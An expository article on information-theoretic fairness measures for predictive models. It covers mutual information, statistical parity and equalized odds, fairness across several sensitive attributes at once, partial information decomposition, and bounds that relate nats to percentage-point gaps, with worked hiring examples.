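# Information-theoretic fairness frameworks for predictions under multiple sensitive attributes

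## Group fairness, sensitive attributes and mutual information

Information-theoretic fairness frameworks are methods for training a predictive model so that its predictions carry little information about sensitive attributes. These attributes, also called protected attributes, are characteristics on which outcomes should not depend, such as sex, race or age. The frameworks belong to the study of group fairness, which compares how a model treats different groups. Individual fairness, a separate field, concerns whether a model treats similar individuals similarly. The frameworks' central quantity, mutual information, comes from the mathematical theory of communication developed in the 1940s.

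### How a model tracks an attribute it never sees

Suppose an employer trains a model on past job applications and uses it to decide whom to invite for interview. To keep the decision fair, the employer deletes names, sex and nationality from every application. Public-sector recruitment frameworks do this routinely, according to *Beyond the Name* (2026). The rest of the application still contains a good deal of information about the applicant.

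Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured how accurately large language models, which employers increasingly use for screening, can guess a candidate's ethnicity and gender from a résumé. They generated 100 résumés to fit Singaporean job listings and made 4,000 variants of them, covering four ethnicities and two genders. Variants of the same résumé had identical qualifications and differed only in a section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. On the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender.

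Ethnicity and gender leaked in different ways. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, inferred ethnicity almost perfectly from the list of languages alone, and its score fell to 0.13 without that list. Its gender inference relied on several items together, scoring 0.47 with languages only, 0.77 with activities also included, 0.86 with volunteering added and 0.98 with hobbies as well. Because languages were always removed last, the experiment doesn't show how much hobbies alone would reveal about ethnicity. *Beyond the Name* notes this weakness of fixed-order tests.

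Outcomes also varied with the markers. Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese male markers most often ranked first of the eight groups, and those with Indian or Malay markers tended to rank last. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical markers, so their figures measure how strongly models react to conspicuous cues and don't estimate discrimination in actual hiring. Attributes also differ in how easily they can be recovered from a résumé. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) used German résumés written by language models. Gender remained strongly recoverable from them even after gendered wording was removed, while ethnicity left only weak traces.

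Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject "fairness through unawareness" because other features can predict the sensitive attribute. They call such features redundant encodings. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives web browsing as an example. When the chapter was written, visiting pinterest.com correlated slightly with being female in the United States, but too slightly to classify anyone. A full browsing history contains many such features, which together predict gender well. If a model relied on the attribute and the developer deletes it, retraining will produce essentially the same function from the redundant encoding. Checking the list of inputs therefore reveals little about whether predictions depend on the attribute. Finding out requires comparing the model's outputs with recorded values of the attribute.

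### Statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds

A is the sensitive attribute, Y is the true label (1 if the applicant is qualified, 0 if not) and Ŷ is the prediction (1 for an invitation). A may be a single attribute or several combined into one variable.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the same rate of favourable predictions in every group. For all groups a and b:

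P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The difference between the two sides is the parity gap.

Equal opportunity looks only at people who deserve the favourable prediction, and requires the same true positive rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equalized odds requires in addition the same false positive rate, that is, the same rate of invitations among the unqualified:

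P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds. Some authors call statistical parity "independence" and equalized odds "separation", as the textbook chapter does. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) also lists sufficiency, which requires the true label to be independent of the attribute given the prediction.

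A model can satisfy one fairness criterion and violate another, as a hypothetical pool of 200 applicants illustrates. In this pool, 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women are qualified. Two models, O and P, each invite 100 applicants.

| Invitations | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Model O, qualified applicants | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Model O, unqualified applicants | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
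| Model O, all applicants | 56 of 100 (56%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |
| Model P, qualified applicants | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Model P, unqualified applicants | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 20 of 60 (33.3%) |
| Model P, all applicants | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Model O satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity, but has a parity gap of 0.12. Model P satisfies statistical parity and equal opportunity but fails equalized odds, because it invites unqualified women at more than twice the rate of unqualified men.

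Model P illustrates an old complaint about statistical parity. Hardt and colleagues, following Dwork and others, note that the criterion lets a firm accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another as long as the percentages accepted match. The textbook chapter adds that the carelessly chosen group then performs worse on the job and acquires a bad track record. Hardt and colleagues also object that parity can rule out a perfect predictor. In the pool above, such a predictor would invite 60% of the men and 40% of the women, which violates parity.

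Equalized odds permits the perfect predictor, but it depends on the label Y. If past managers judged women's work unfairly, Y records those judgements, and equalizing error rates measured against Y does not correct them. *Classification* makes this point and suggests that, where people cannot agree on an adequate label, it may be right not to use supervised learning.

The two criteria also conflict arithmetically. Suppose a model satisfies equalized odds, with true positive rate t and false positive rate f in both groups. Then group a receives invitations at the rate

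P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = f + (t − f) · P(Y = 1 | A = a)

and the parity gap equals (t − f) times the difference in the share of qualified people. For Model O that is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.12. The gap disappears only if both groups have the same share of qualified people, or if t = f, in which case the model invites qualified and unqualified people at the same rate and is useless for selection.

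### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Each criterion compares rates group by group. Information theory replaces the comparisons with a single number for the dependence between Ŷ and A, and it builds that number from entropy. The entropy of a variable X with probabilities p(x) is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

where the sum runs over the values of X. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when one value is certain, and for two equally likely values it is ln 2, or about 0.693. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The conditional entropy H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Z is known.

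The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two distributions p and q over the same values:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence D is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. Everything below depends on this fact, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives a short proof. Let r(x) = p(x)/q(x), so that D is the average of r ln r under q. The function r ln r is strictly convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average of r. The average of r under q is Σ p(x) = 1, and 1 · ln 1 = 0, so D ≥ 0. Equality requires r to be constant, so r must equal 1 everywhere and p = q.

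Mutual information is the divergence between the actual joint distribution of two variables and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent:

I(Ŷ; A) = Σ p(ŷ, a) ln [p(ŷ, a) / (p(ŷ) p(a))]

The mutual information between the attribute A and the prediction Ŷ equals H(A) − H(A | Ŷ), one of several identities in *Entropy and Graphs* (2013). This is how much seeing the prediction reduces uncertainty about the attribute. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the prediction by the same amount.

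Conditional mutual information does the same within each level of a third variable and averages the results:

I(Ŷ; A | Y) = Σ P(Y = y) · I(Ŷ; A | Y = y)

Here is the calculation for Model O. Dividing its counts by 200 gives the joint distribution:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Not invited | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If prediction and sex were independent, every cell would hold 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The two cells with 0.28 each contribute 0.28 × ln(0.28/0.25) = 0.0317. The two with 0.22 each contribute 0.22 × ln(0.22/0.25) = −0.0281. The sum of all four is

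I(Ŷ; A) = 2 × 0.0317 − 2 × 0.0281 ≈ 0.0072 nats

The initial uncertainty about an applicant's sex was 0.693 nats, and learning Model O's decision removes 0.0072 nats, or about 1% of it. The difference in rates is 12 percentage points, so a small value of mutual information doesn't mean the gap is negligible. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) calls I(Ŷ; A) itself the "Statistical Parity Gap", which could be confused with the difference in rates.

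### Why zero information means parity

At exactly zero the ambiguity vanishes. The following statements are equivalent, each to the next:

1. I(Ŷ; A) = 0.
2. D(p(ŷ, a) ‖ p(ŷ) p(a)) = 0, by the definition of mutual information.
3. p(ŷ, a) = p(ŷ) p(a) for every ŷ and a, because a divergence is zero only between identical distributions.
4. p(ŷ | a) = p(ŷ) for every ŷ and every group a that has members, on dividing both sides by p(a).
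5. p(ŷ | a) = p(ŷ | b) for every ŷ and all groups a and b. This follows from line 4 at once. In the other direction, p(ŷ) is the average of p(ŷ | a) over the groups, and an average of equal numbers is that same number.
6. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), if Ŷ has only two values, since the probability of Ŷ = 0 is then fixed as well.

Line 6 is statistical parity. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021) state the equivalence as a lemma in *INFOFAIR* and build their training method on it. The argument doesn't assume that there are only two groups, so it also covers a joint attribute with dozens of values. With more than two possible predictions, line 5 is the natural form of the criterion, and it requires the whole distribution of predictions to match across groups.

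Many models output a score, and the employer invites everyone above a threshold. If the score contains no information about A, neither does any decision made by applying the same threshold to everyone. But invitation rates can be equal across groups at one threshold even when the score distributions differ, and the rates would then differ at some other threshold.

For equalized odds the argument runs inside each level of the true label:

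1. I(Ŷ; A | Y) = 0.
2. I(Ŷ; A | Y = y) = 0 for every y that occurs, because a weighted sum of non-negative terms is zero only if each term is.
3. p(ŷ | y, a) = p(ŷ | y, b) for every ŷ, every such y and all groups a and b with members at that y, by the argument for statistical parity applied to the people with label y.
4. With two labels and two predictions, the true positive rates are equal (y = 1) and the false positive rates are equal (y = 0).

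Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018), in *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, define equalized odds as zero conditional mutual information, without using rates. Equal opportunity keeps only the term for y = 1, and *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) uses it in this form. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, keep both terms but replace the weights P(Y = y) with positive weights that the user chooses. The measure is still zero in the same cases, but all its other values change.

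Reducing either I(Ŷ; A) or I(Ŷ; A | Y) to zero does not guarantee that the other is zero. Model P's invitation rates are equal across groups, so I(Ŷ; A) = 0. The rates are also equal among qualified applicants, who therefore contribute nothing to I(Ŷ; A | Y). Among unqualified applicants, the same sum over four cells gives 0.0297 nats, and since they make up half the pool, I(Ŷ; A | Y) ≈ 0.0149 nats. For Model O, I(Ŷ; A) is 0.0072 nats and I(Ŷ; A | Y) is zero.

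### Frameworks and measures

An information framework produces a model. Given training data, a choice of sensitive attributes and a weight for fairness, it searches for parameters that keep both the prediction error and the mutual information between predictions and sensitive attributes low. Kang and colleagues, for instance, minimise the ordinary training loss plus a multiple of I(Ŷ; A). A discrimination measure uses a set of data to score how unequally an existing model treats people. The parity gap for Model O, for example, is 0.12. One formula can do both jobs. Monnier and colleagues add mutual information to the loss during training, then report it alongside differences in rates as a score for the result. In training, an optimiser must be able to reduce the formula's value using gradients estimated from small batches of data, whereas in an audit someone must be able to judge whether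 that value is acceptable.

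## Several sensitive attributes: taken together or one at a time

An information-theoretic framework can limit what predictions reveal about each sensitive attribute separately, or about the joint attribute, which combines all of a person's sensitive attributes into one variable. Handling each attribute separately requires less data, but it can miss unequal treatment of people with particular combinations of attributes.

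### The checkerboard

Kang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drawing of job applicants who are male or female and belong to one of two imaginary races, green and orange. Men and women receive offers at the same rate, and so do green and orange applicants. Yet green men and orange women receive fewer offers than orange men and green women.

Suppose that sex and race are independent and evenly split, so that each of the four subgroups makes up a quarter of the pool, and that the model invites applicants at these rates:

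| Invitation rate | Green | Orange | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Women | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The invitation rate is 50% for men, women, green applicants and orange applicants alike, so the prediction carries zero information about sex and zero about race. The joint attribute is another matter. In every subgroup one decision has probability 0.6 and the other 0.4, against 0.5 each in the whole pool. Each subgroup therefore diverges from the pool by

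0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.1094 − 0.0893 ≈ 0.020 nats

and the average over the four, which is the mutual information between the prediction and the joint attribute, is also 0.020 nats.

In a far more extreme case, the model invites every orange man and green woman and nobody else. The joint information then rises to ln 2 (0.693 nats), which is all the uncertainty about the decision, but the information about sex alone and race alone is still zero. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) uses an intermediate version, with rates of 75% and 25%, to show that checking attributes separately is not enough.

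### Parity on the joint attribute covers every subset

The reverse failure cannot happen. The chain rule for mutual information splits the joint information into two terms:

I(Ŷ; A₁, A₂) = I(Ŷ; A₁) + I(Ŷ; A₂ | A₁)

To derive it, write the logarithm in the definition of mutual information as a sum,

ln [p(ŷ | a₁, a₂) / p(ŷ)] = ln [p(ŷ | a₁) / p(ŷ)] + ln [p(ŷ | a₁, a₂) / p(ŷ | a₁)]

and average both sides over the population. Neither term on the right of the chain rule can be negative. If the joint information is zero, both terms must be zero, and the prediction carries no information about A₁. The argument works equally well if A₁ stands for any selection of the attributes and A₂ for all the others.

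Kang and colleagues state that, under statistical parity, a model that is fair with respect to the joint attribute is fair with respect to every subset of its attributes. They note that someone who cares about only some of the attributes therefore doesn't have to retrain the model. When the joint information is small but not zero, the information about any subset is still no larger, by the chain rule. Applying the same rule within each level of the true label extends the result to equalized odds.

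In the checkerboard, the term for sex is zero and the term for race given sex is 0.020 nats. Being orange raises a man's chance of an invitation by 20 percentage points and lowers a woman's by the same amount, so the effects cancel when the sexes are pooled. Pooling can hide a gap in this way, but a gap between larger groups is never wider than the widest gap among their subgroups, because the rate for a larger group, such as women, is a weighted average of the rates for its subgroups, green and orange women.

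The difficulty with the joint attribute is the number of subgroups, which each new attribute multiplies by the number of values it can take. Two sexes, five races and four age bands make 40 subgroups, and adding a yes-or-no question about disability makes 80. Ten binary attributes produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subgroups, so a dataset of 10,000 people has fewer than ten per subgroup on average, and sampling error becomes severe. Twenty binary attributes produce more than a million subgroups. Molina and Loiseau put the number of legally protected attributes in many applications at 10 to 20. Even in a 1990 US census dataset of 2,458,285 people, they could not find every combination of subgroup and prediction, and had to use selections of eight attributes.

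### When separate attributes are enough

Because single attributes are so much easier to measure, Molina and Loiseau ask what they reveal about the subgroups. They compare two subgroups a and b by the logarithm of the ratio of their rates:

u(y, a, b) = | ln [P(Ŷ = y | A = a) / P(Ŷ = y | A = b)] |

Intersectional unfairness is the largest value of u over all predictions and all pairs of subgroups. Marginal unfairness is the same quantity computed for one attribute alone.

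Marginal figures determine the intersectional one exactly under two conditions. The attributes must be mutually independent in the population, and they must also be mutually independent among people who receive the same prediction. Bayes' rule then gives

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y) × ∏ₖ [P(Ŷ = y | Aₖ = aₖ) / P(Ŷ = y)]

so each attribute multiplies the overall rate by a factor of its own. The subgroup with the lowest rate is the one that combines the least favourable value of every attribute. For each prediction, the largest log ratio between subgroups is the sum of the largest log ratios for the separate attributes, and intersectional unfairness is the biggest such sum.

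Molina and Loiseau concede that real data almost never meet these conditions. The conditions are especially restrictive for yes-or-no decisions. If men and orange applicants were both over-represented among the invited, both would be under-represented among the rejected, and sex and race would correlate in the combined pool. So when both conditions hold exactly, at most one attribute can affect the decision.

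A version that considers only invitations is less demanding, since it requires the attributes to be independent in the pool and among the invited but not among the rejected. Suppose the model invites 60% of men, 40% of women, 55% of orange applicants and 45% of green ones. The formula gives rates of 66% for orange men, 54% for green men, 44% for orange women and 36% for green women. The log ratio is 0.405 for sex and 0.201 for race, and their sum, 0.606, is the log ratio between orange men and green women. Checking each attribute separately would show a ratio of at most 1.5, but the largest ratio between subgroups is 1.83.

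The checkerboard violates the second condition. Sex and race are independent in the pool, but the invited men are mostly orange and the invited women mostly green.

For the general case, Molina and Loiseau replace the guarantee for every subgroup with a bound that holds in most comparisons. They draw a prediction at random, then independently draw two people who received it, and compute u for their subgroups. They call a model "probably intersectionally fair" at level (ε, δ) if u exceeds ε with probability at most δ.

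Computing the bound takes three steps:

1. For each person, divide the probability of their subgroup by the product of the probabilities of their separate attribute values, and take the logarithm. The standard deviation of this number across the population is σ, which is zero if the attributes are independent.
2. Repeat the calculation with every probability taken among people who received the same prediction. This standard deviation is σ_Y.
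3. Apply Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable strays far from its mean. With M as the value that intersectional unfairness would have in the independent case, the bound is

ε = M + 2√2 · s / √δ, where s = (σ^(2/3) + σ_Y^(2/3))^(3/2)

In the checkerboard with rates of 60% and 40%, M and σ are both zero and σ_Y is about 0.199. For δ = 0.1 the bound is 1.78, so the rates differ by a factor of at most 5.9 in at least 90% of comparisons. The true factor never exceeds 1.5, so the bound is valid but not very informative. Molina and Loiseau report the same looseness in their census tests. The bound's advantage is that the accuracy of the estimate of s depends on the size of the whole sample rather than that of each subgroup.

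The simple sum M did better in those tests and was, on average, reasonably close to the true intersectional unfairness. But M is zero for any checkerboard, and it was also close to zero on randomly generated distributions with ten attributes. Molina and Loiseau therefore merge attributes one pair at a time, as long as the data contain enough people in every merged group. At each step they choose the pair that leaves the smallest s. Merging sex with race would reveal the unfairness in the checkerboard.

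### Correcting one attribute at a time

In the checkerboard, parity on single attributes fails to help the subgroups. Correcting a model for one attribute can also make it less fair on another. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, measured how often this happens. They tested 11 fairness-improving methods on five datasets covering income, reoffending, loan default and healthcare use. Each dataset has two sensitive attributes: sex, and either race or age. They corrected for one attribute and measured unfairness on the other, using four types of model and three measures based on differences in rates. They averaged 20 runs for each scenario.

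Correcting for one attribute increased unfairness on the neglected attribute in 57.5% of scenarios on average across the methods, and in 88.3% with the worst method. The average is not far above what chance would produce, since a correction that changed the other attribute's figures at random would worsen them about half the time. But chance is a poor explanation for the large effects. Chen and colleagues found a statistically significant and large increase in 29.1% of scenarios on average, and in 69.2% for the method with the most such increases. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that its predictions reveal little about the chosen attribute, increased unfairness on the other attribute in 64.2% of scenarios.

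Reject option classification, one of the worst performers, changes borderline decisions to give favourable outcomes to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the advantaged group. If the correction targets sex, the borderline cases tend to be white women and non-white men, who each belong to one advantaged group and one disadvantaged group. The method then favours the white women over the non-white men, which widens the race gap.

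Chen and colleagues also found less harm in datasets where the two advantaged groups overlapped more, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across ten tasks. This evidence is thin because the ten tasks come from only five datasets and the correlations between the attributes were tiny, from −0.07 to 0.10.

Giving a method both attributes at once did not reliably shrink the largest gap between subgroups. The gap shrank in 98.3% of scenarios with MAAT, the best method, but in only 36.7% with adversarial debiasing and 6.7% with reject option classification. MAAT combines a model trained for performance with separate fairness models for each attribute, so building from single attributes can work in practice on data like these. Handling two attributes instead of one raised the average loss of accuracy only slightly, from 2.1% to 2.4%, but roughly doubled the loss in F1 score, from 0.8% to 1.7%.

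### Effects that add up and effects of combination

The joint information registers every kind of unequal treatment, but as a single total. Here are three pools with the same four equal subgroups as before and very nearly the same joint information:

| | Checkerboard | Sex only | Sex and race add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green men | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Orange men | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| Green women | 60% | 40% | 36% |
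| Orange women | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Information about sex (nats) | 0 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Information about race (nats) | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Joint information (nats) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

In the last pool, the invitation rate is 14 percentage points higher for men than for women of the same color, and 14 points higher for orange people than for green people of the same gender. In the checkerboard, neither attribute alone affects the invitation rate. An employer who knew only the joint total could not tell whether to look for a bias against women, two separate biases, or a bias against particular combinations.

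Partial information decomposition tries to split the total accordingly. Williams and Beer introduced it in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). With two attributes there are four parts. Redundant information (R) is what either attribute supplies on its own, unique information (U₁ and U₂) is what only one of them supplies, and synergistic information (S) is available only from the two together. The parts must satisfy three equations:

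I(Ŷ; A₁) = R + U₁

I(Ŷ; A₂) = R + U₂

I(Ŷ; A₁, A₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

In the checkerboard, both single-attribute terms are zero, so if no part can be negative, R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero and the whole 0.020 nats is synergy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 definitions of the parts. For two attributes, 14 of them satisfy axioms that imply this result, although some of the 14 apply only to continuous Gaussian variables.

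Most other cases have no agreed answer, because three equations cannot determine four unknowns. They determine only the difference between synergy and redundancy, S − R, which equals the joint information minus the two single-attribute terms. The analyst has to choose a definition of redundancy, and different definitions can give very different answers. For each possible prediction, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two attributes give about it, then average these amounts over all predictions. Under their definition, the pool in which sex and race add up has 0.010 nats of redundancy, no unique information and 0.010 nats of synergy. Half the total counts as synergy, even though neither attribute's effect on the rate depends on the other.

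*Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (Griffith and Ho, 2014) considers a stricter definition, which counts information about the target as redundant only if a variable computable from each attribute alone can provide it. Independent attributes have no such variable in common apart from a constant, so redundancy in the same pool is zero, and synergy falls to 0.0002 nats, or 1% of the total. Researchers disagree even about simple rules, such as inviting only orange men. According to Griffith and Ho, they agree only that redundancy in an example of this form lies between 0 and 0.311 bits (0.216 nats), so synergy could be anywhere from 23% to 62% of the total.

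Liardi and colleagues find no consensus on a definition after 16 years of proposals, and they show that part of the disagreement is unavoidable. A user might want non-negative parts, results that don't depend on how the outcomes are labelled, and no redundancy between two independent variables about a target that copies them both. With three or more sources, no definition that keeps the most basic axioms has all three properties. Some newer definitions allow negative parts, which are interpreted as misinformation.

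In the main application to social identities, *Untangling Synergistic Effects of Intersecting Social Identities with Partial Information Decomposition*, Varley and Kaminski (2022) analysed ten years of US census survey data on full-time workers aged 25 to 65. They divided income into four bands and resampled the data to include equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Race and sex together carried 0.057 bits (0.040 nats) of information about income. Using the Williams and Beer definition, they classified 51% of this information as synergistic, 42% as redundant and 7% as unique.

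They compared this with the information that race and income carry about health, which has almost the same total, 0.06 bits, but 71% of it was unique to income and only 15% was synergistic. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on joint totals. A second definition of the parts gave similar patterns in both cases.

The 51% figure is less certain because it depends on how redundancy is defined. Resampling made race and sex independent, so the stricter definition that Griffith and Ho consider would set redundancy to zero. Synergy minus redundancy is 9% of the total under every definition, so under the stricter one synergy would also be 9%.

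Synergy also does not indicate whether a combination of attributes helps or harms a group. Varley and Kaminski report average incomes of $35,909 for Black women and $39,007 for everyone who is Black or a woman, and treat the difference as a synergistic cost to Black women. But additive penalties for race and sex would also produce such a difference. In their regression, being Black and being female each lower the income band by about 0.6, and the interaction term is positive, at 0.44, so Black women's shortfall relative to white men is smaller than the sum of the two separate penalties. White men average $56,213, well above the rest, which Varley and Kaminski describe as a synergistic reward.

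The decomposition soon becomes impractical as attributes are added. Two attributes give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166 and five give 7,579. Six give 7,828,352, which Varley and Kaminski mistakenly report as the number for five. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) calls the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources and lists alternatives that need less computation, such as calculating only the parts of interest or a single number for the balance between synergy and redundancy.

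## What a small amount of information guarantees, and what it does not

A prediction that carries zero information about the joint attribute gives every subgroup the same rate of favourable predictions. Trained models seldom reach zero, and Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025) point out in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* that exact parity is often unattainable. Many methods therefore only keep the information below a small limit. How well a given limit protects a subgroup depends heavily on the subgroup's size. Even a limit of zero permits several other kinds of unfairness.

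### From nats to percentage points

Let pₐ be the share of the population in subgroup a, rₐ the rate at which the model accepts its members, and r the overall acceptance rate. The mutual information is then a weighted sum of divergences, one for each subgroup:

I(Ŷ; A) = Σ pₐ D(rₐ ‖ r)

where D(rₐ ‖ r) = rₐ ln(rₐ/r) + (1 − rₐ) ln[(1 − rₐ)/(1 − r)]

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, start from this form to bound the parity gap. The next step is to turn each divergence into a difference in rates, which Pinsker's inequality does:

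D(rₐ ‖ r) ≥ 2(rₐ − r)²

For yes-or-no decisions, we can prove the inequality by fixing r and defining f(x) = D(x ‖ r) − 2(x − r)². Both f and its first derivative are zero at x = r. The second derivative, 1/[x(1 − x)] − 4, is never negative because x(1 − x) is at most 1/4. So f is convex and its minimum is zero, which means D(x ‖ r) ≥ 2(x − r)².

Putting Pinsker's inequality into the weighted sum gives

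I ≥ 2 Σ pₐ(rₐ − r)²

No term in this sum is negative, so each one alone is at most I. For a subgroup with share p, the deviation from the overall rate is therefore limited:

|rₐ − r| ≤ √(I/(2p))

For two subgroups with shares p and q, let d and e be their deviations from the overall rate. The sum above implies pd² + qe² ≤ I/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (|d| + |e|)² ≤ (pd² + qe²)(1/p + 1/q), so

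gap ≤ √((I/2)(1/p + 1/q))

When the two subgroups are equal halves of the population, the bound simplifies to √(2I). Model O, which invited 56% of men and 44% of women, had 0.0072 nats of information. This gives a bound of 12.0 percentage points, almost exactly the actual gap of 12.

Gupta and colleagues prove a looser bound because their measure of the distance between two distributions counts every difference twice. For equal halves and 0.005 nats, their limit is about 20 points instead of 10. With many subgroups, their limit grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the smallest subgroup's share of the population, whereas the one above grows in proportion to 1/√p. If the smallest subgroup is 1% of the population, their limit exceeds 100 points and so excludes nothing.

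The derivation also works for more than two outcomes if the total variation distance replaces the difference in rates. When it is applied to a representation, it covers every classifier that later uses that representation.

### Small subgroups

The share p in the denominator makes a large difference:

| Subgroup's share | Largest possible deviation at 0.005 nats | Information limit that guarantees at most 5 points |
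|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 points | 0.0025 nats |
| 10% | 16 points | 0.0005 nats |
| 5% | 22 points | 0.00025 nats |
| 1% | 50 points | 0.00005 nats |

At 0.1% the formula gives 158 points, which is no limit. Error in the estimate of I can also easily exceed the small values in the last column.

Such deviations can really occur at low levels of information. Suppose a model accepts 10% of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population, and 50% of everyone else. The overall rate is 49.6%. The subgroup's divergence is large, at 0.362 nats, but its weight is only 0.01. For everyone else the divergence is 0.00003 nats. The total is

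I = 0.01 × 0.362 + 0.99 × 0.00003 ≈ 0.00365 nats

The gap here is 40 points, just below the bound of 43 points for these shares. Between two groups of equal size, the same amount of information would mean a gap of about 8.5 points, so assuming equal groups would underestimate the actual gap by a factor of almost five.

An information limit works better as a guarantee about the population as a whole. Subgroups that deviate by d or more can contain at most I/(2d²) of the population. At 0.005 nats, subgroups that deviate by 20 percentage points or more can contain at most 6.25% of people, but a minority of 6% could still bear all of the unfairness.

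Monnier and colleagues also report low information alongside large gaps on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. They formed eight subgroups by sex, race and relationship status. A model trained without a fairness penalty scored 0.0037, yet some pairs of subgroups differed by more than 20 points. The score should be treated with some caution, because an unpenalised model scored 0.0283 on the same dataset with 20 subgroups formed by sex and race.

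Researchers disagree about whether weighting by size is acceptable. Molina and Loiseau criticise earlier measures that weight each subgroup's unfairness by its size, because such measures permit very high unfairness towards tiny subgroups. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) similarly criticises a criterion that disregards subgroups with few members in the data. Mutual information is open to the same criticism. However, Molina and Loiseau also suggest that an algorithm which discriminates against one person in a thousand could count as fair to an extent, and that it may be possible to compensate so few people directly. This argument is weaker if the same small subgroup loses out repeatedly, since compensation for a single decision would not cover the accumulated harm.

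Dividing I by the entropy of the attribute, H(A), is a possible remedy, but it fails for a joint attribute with many values. *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (Hertweck and Räz, 2021) uses this normalisation to evaluate models. In the rare-subgroup example, the normalised value is 6.5%, compared with 0.5% for equal halves with the same information. If the other 99% of people are divided equally into ten subgroups, all with the 50% acceptance rate, H(A) rises to 2.34 nats and the normalised value drops to 0.16%. Checking each subgroup's rate directly is more reliable if the subgroup is large enough to measure.

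### From percentage points back to nats

The conversion also works in the other direction. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, any divergence satisfies

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q) ≤ Σ p(p/q − 1) = Σ (p − q)²/q

The last expression is the chi-square divergence. For a yes-or-no decision it equals (rₐ − r)²/[r(1 − r)], and the weighted sum over subgroups gives

I ≤ Σ pₐ(rₐ − r)² / [r(1 − r)]

The information is at most the weighted mean squared deviation divided by r(1 − r). Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021) prove the general inequality for discrete attributes in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*. For example, if every subgroup's rate is within 5 percentage points of an overall rate of 50%, the information is at most 0.0025/0.25 = 0.01 nats. In the rare-subgroup example, Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.0032 nats and the reverse bound gives an upper bound of 0.0063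 nats. The true value is 0.00365 nats.

Lowy and colleagues argue that a small chi-square value guarantees small violations by other measures too, and that the looseness of their bounds doesn't matter in practice. It does matter for small subgroups, because the paper's limit on a subgroup's deviation divides the square root of the chi-square value by the smallest subgroup's share. In the rare-subgroup example, that limit is almost 800 points. The paper also bounds a measure that multiplies each deviation by the subgroup's share, which counts the 39.6-point shortfall as only 0.4 points. Keeping the shares inside the sum gives a much tighter limit of ½√(χ²/p), or 39.8 points, where χ² is the chi-square value and p is the subgroup's share.

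The reverse bound can also expose errors in published results. Monnier and colleagues report information of 0.32 for one setting of an older method that they compare with their own. In the same row, the absolute deviations of all subgroups from the overall rate add up to only 0.021. If the overall rate is between 1% and 99%, the information can be at most 0.045 nats under the bound. Outside that range, the entropy of the decision is below 0.057 nats, and mutual information cannot exceed that entropy. The two reported figures therefore cannot describe the same decisions.

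### When acceptance is rare

Both bounds concern differences in rates. Two rates can differ only slightly and still have a very large ratio, particularly if the model accepts few people. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and a model accepts 2% of the men and none of the women. The gap is only 2 points because the model also rejects nearly all the men, and the information is 0.0070 nats, slightly less than for Model O.

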